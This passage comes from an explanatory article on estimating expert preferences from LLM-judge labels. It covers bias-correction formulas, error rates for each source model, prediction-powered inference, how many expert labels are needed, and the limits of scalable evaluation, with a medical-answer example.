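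The correction requires accurate error rates. If the developer used a 15% error rate from another dataset instead of the 30%, the result would be (0.62 − 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.15) = 63%, and it would look as if the judge had been slightly unfair to A. Lee and colleagues show that the formula still works if A's answers are better more often in one dataset than in the other, but only if the judge's two error rates stay the same, which they may not in a new domain.

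### Error rates for each source model

A judge's error rates can also differ between the models it evaluates, which is why the fourth step treats each pairing separately. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large mark answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to difficult multiple-choice questions. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead over Qwen in biology, with 95% intervals:

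| Method | Gemma's lead in points |
|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 |
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 (−17 to −8) |
| Correction with the same error rates for both models | −33.0 (−49 to −19) |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 (−64 to +53) |
| Prediction-powered inference, separately for each model | +14.9 (+6 to +24) |

Mistral Large is unrelated to both models, so neither self-preference nor family preference can explain why it picked the wrong winner. Gemma 4 31B, from the same family as Gemma 3, also picked the wrong winner. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when Gemma 3 had written them.

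A useful warning sign is a small difference between the share of right answers that a judge accepts and the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The correction formula divides by this difference, so a value near zero greatly magnifies any error. The difference was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's, compared with 0.60 in the worked example. These figures come from exam questions, so their sizes may not carry over to clinicians' preferences, but applying one model's error rates to another model's answers carries the same risk there.

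### How many expert labels does it take?

In the worked example, suppose the expert sample has 100 pairs in which experts prefer A and 100 in which they prefer B. The corrected estimate of 53% then has a margin of error of about 9 points, even with unlimited judge labels. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 62%, so the developer can't tell which model is better.

An estimate from the expert labels alone would be more precise, because 200 randomly drawn pairs give a margin of error of only 7 points. If a judge is equally accurate on both kinds of pair, it must be more than about 85% accurate for the formula to be more precise than the expert labels alone. Lee and colleagues found that none of seven recent judges was good enough on votes from Chatbot Arena, although GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval.

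Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same labels. It starts with the experts' result on the sample and uses the judge to adjust for a sample that happens to be unrepresentative:

estimate = experts' rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the full dataset − judge's rate on the sample)

Suppose experts prefer A in 56% of the sampled pairs and the judge picks A in 64% of them. The judge picks A in 62% of the full dataset, which suggests that the sample has slightly too many pairs in which A is better. The weight λ depends on how closely the judge follows the experts, and its best value here is about 0.63. The estimated expert preference for A in the full dataset is therefore 56 + 0.63 × (62 − 64), or about 54.7%. If the judge's verdicts were unrelated to the experts', the best λ would be zero and the estimate would stay at 56%.

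These are the margins for the worked example, calculated with the variance formulas that Lee and colleagues and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) give:

| Method, with 200 expert labels | Margin of error in points |
|---|---|
| Correction formula | 8.7 |
| Expert labels alone | 6.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference with λ = 1 | 6.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best λ | 5.4 |

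According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026), a large supply of judge labels reduces the number of expert labels needed by a fraction roughly equal to the square of the correlation between judge and experts. In the example, the correlation is 0.62, so the developer needs about 38% fewer expert labels. For the margin of error around 53% to exclude a tie, that means about 530 expert labels with the judge instead of about 860 without it.

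The share of human labels saved varies in practice. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) added Claude 3 Sonnet's judgments to 30 human annotations on a search-ranking benchmark and reduced the standard error by 21%, equivalent to saving about 38% of the human labels. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68% of chatbot comparisons. If there were no ties and each side won half the time, a judge with that level of agreement would save only about 13% of the human labels.

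Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can cut the number of expert labels needed by more than half. In their experiments, larger savings were rare and occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones. This limit matters most for new models, which may well be better than any available judge.

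Dorner and colleagues also show how a fairly accurate judge can rank models better than itself in the wrong order. Suppose a judge marks true-or-false questions by comparing each answer with its own, and each stronger model gets every question right that the judge does, plus some that the judge gets wrong. The judge marks those extra right answers wrong because they differ from its own, so the best model, which has the most of them, gets the lowest score.

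A judge can have high overall agreement with experts and still rank models in the wrong order. A judge that agrees with experts 85% of the time could, in the worst case, overrate one model by 15 percentage points and underrate another by 15. Agreement alone therefore guarantees the right order only for models more than 30 points apart.

Leaving out the experts also makes results look more precise than they are. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) compared translation systems using a model's scores alone, and their 95% intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Combining the scores with human labels brought this close to 95%. But with few human labels, the standard significance test could produce too many false positives, so they propose a permutation test as more reliable.

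### Why a neutral judge can still mislabel medical answers

Removing self-preference makes a judge treat authors alike, but it doesn't correct errors the judge makes regardless of who wrote the answers, such as overlooking an omission or, in the postpartum example, preferring answer A for its breadth.

Correcting a win rate leaves the individual labels unchanged. In 100 pairs from the worked example, the judge picks A 62 times, and experts would disagree with about 14 of those picks. It picks B 38 times, and experts would disagree with about 5. The formula corrects the total but doesn't identify which 19 or so labels are wrong, so a model trained on the dataset still learns from them.

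The developer could instead train on probabilities, using 77% for A when the judge picks A and 86% for B when it picks B. But this assumes that the judge is as reliable on a question about self-harm as on one about vitamins.

A random sample may also contain too few of the cases that matter most. If 5% of the questions are emergencies, 200 pairs will include about ten. Even if the judge gets all ten right, its true error rate on emergencies could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The developer should therefore have experts label extra emergency pairs, but still count emergencies as 5% of the total when calculating overall rates. If the judge gets all of 100 emergency pairs right, the upper limit falls to 3%.
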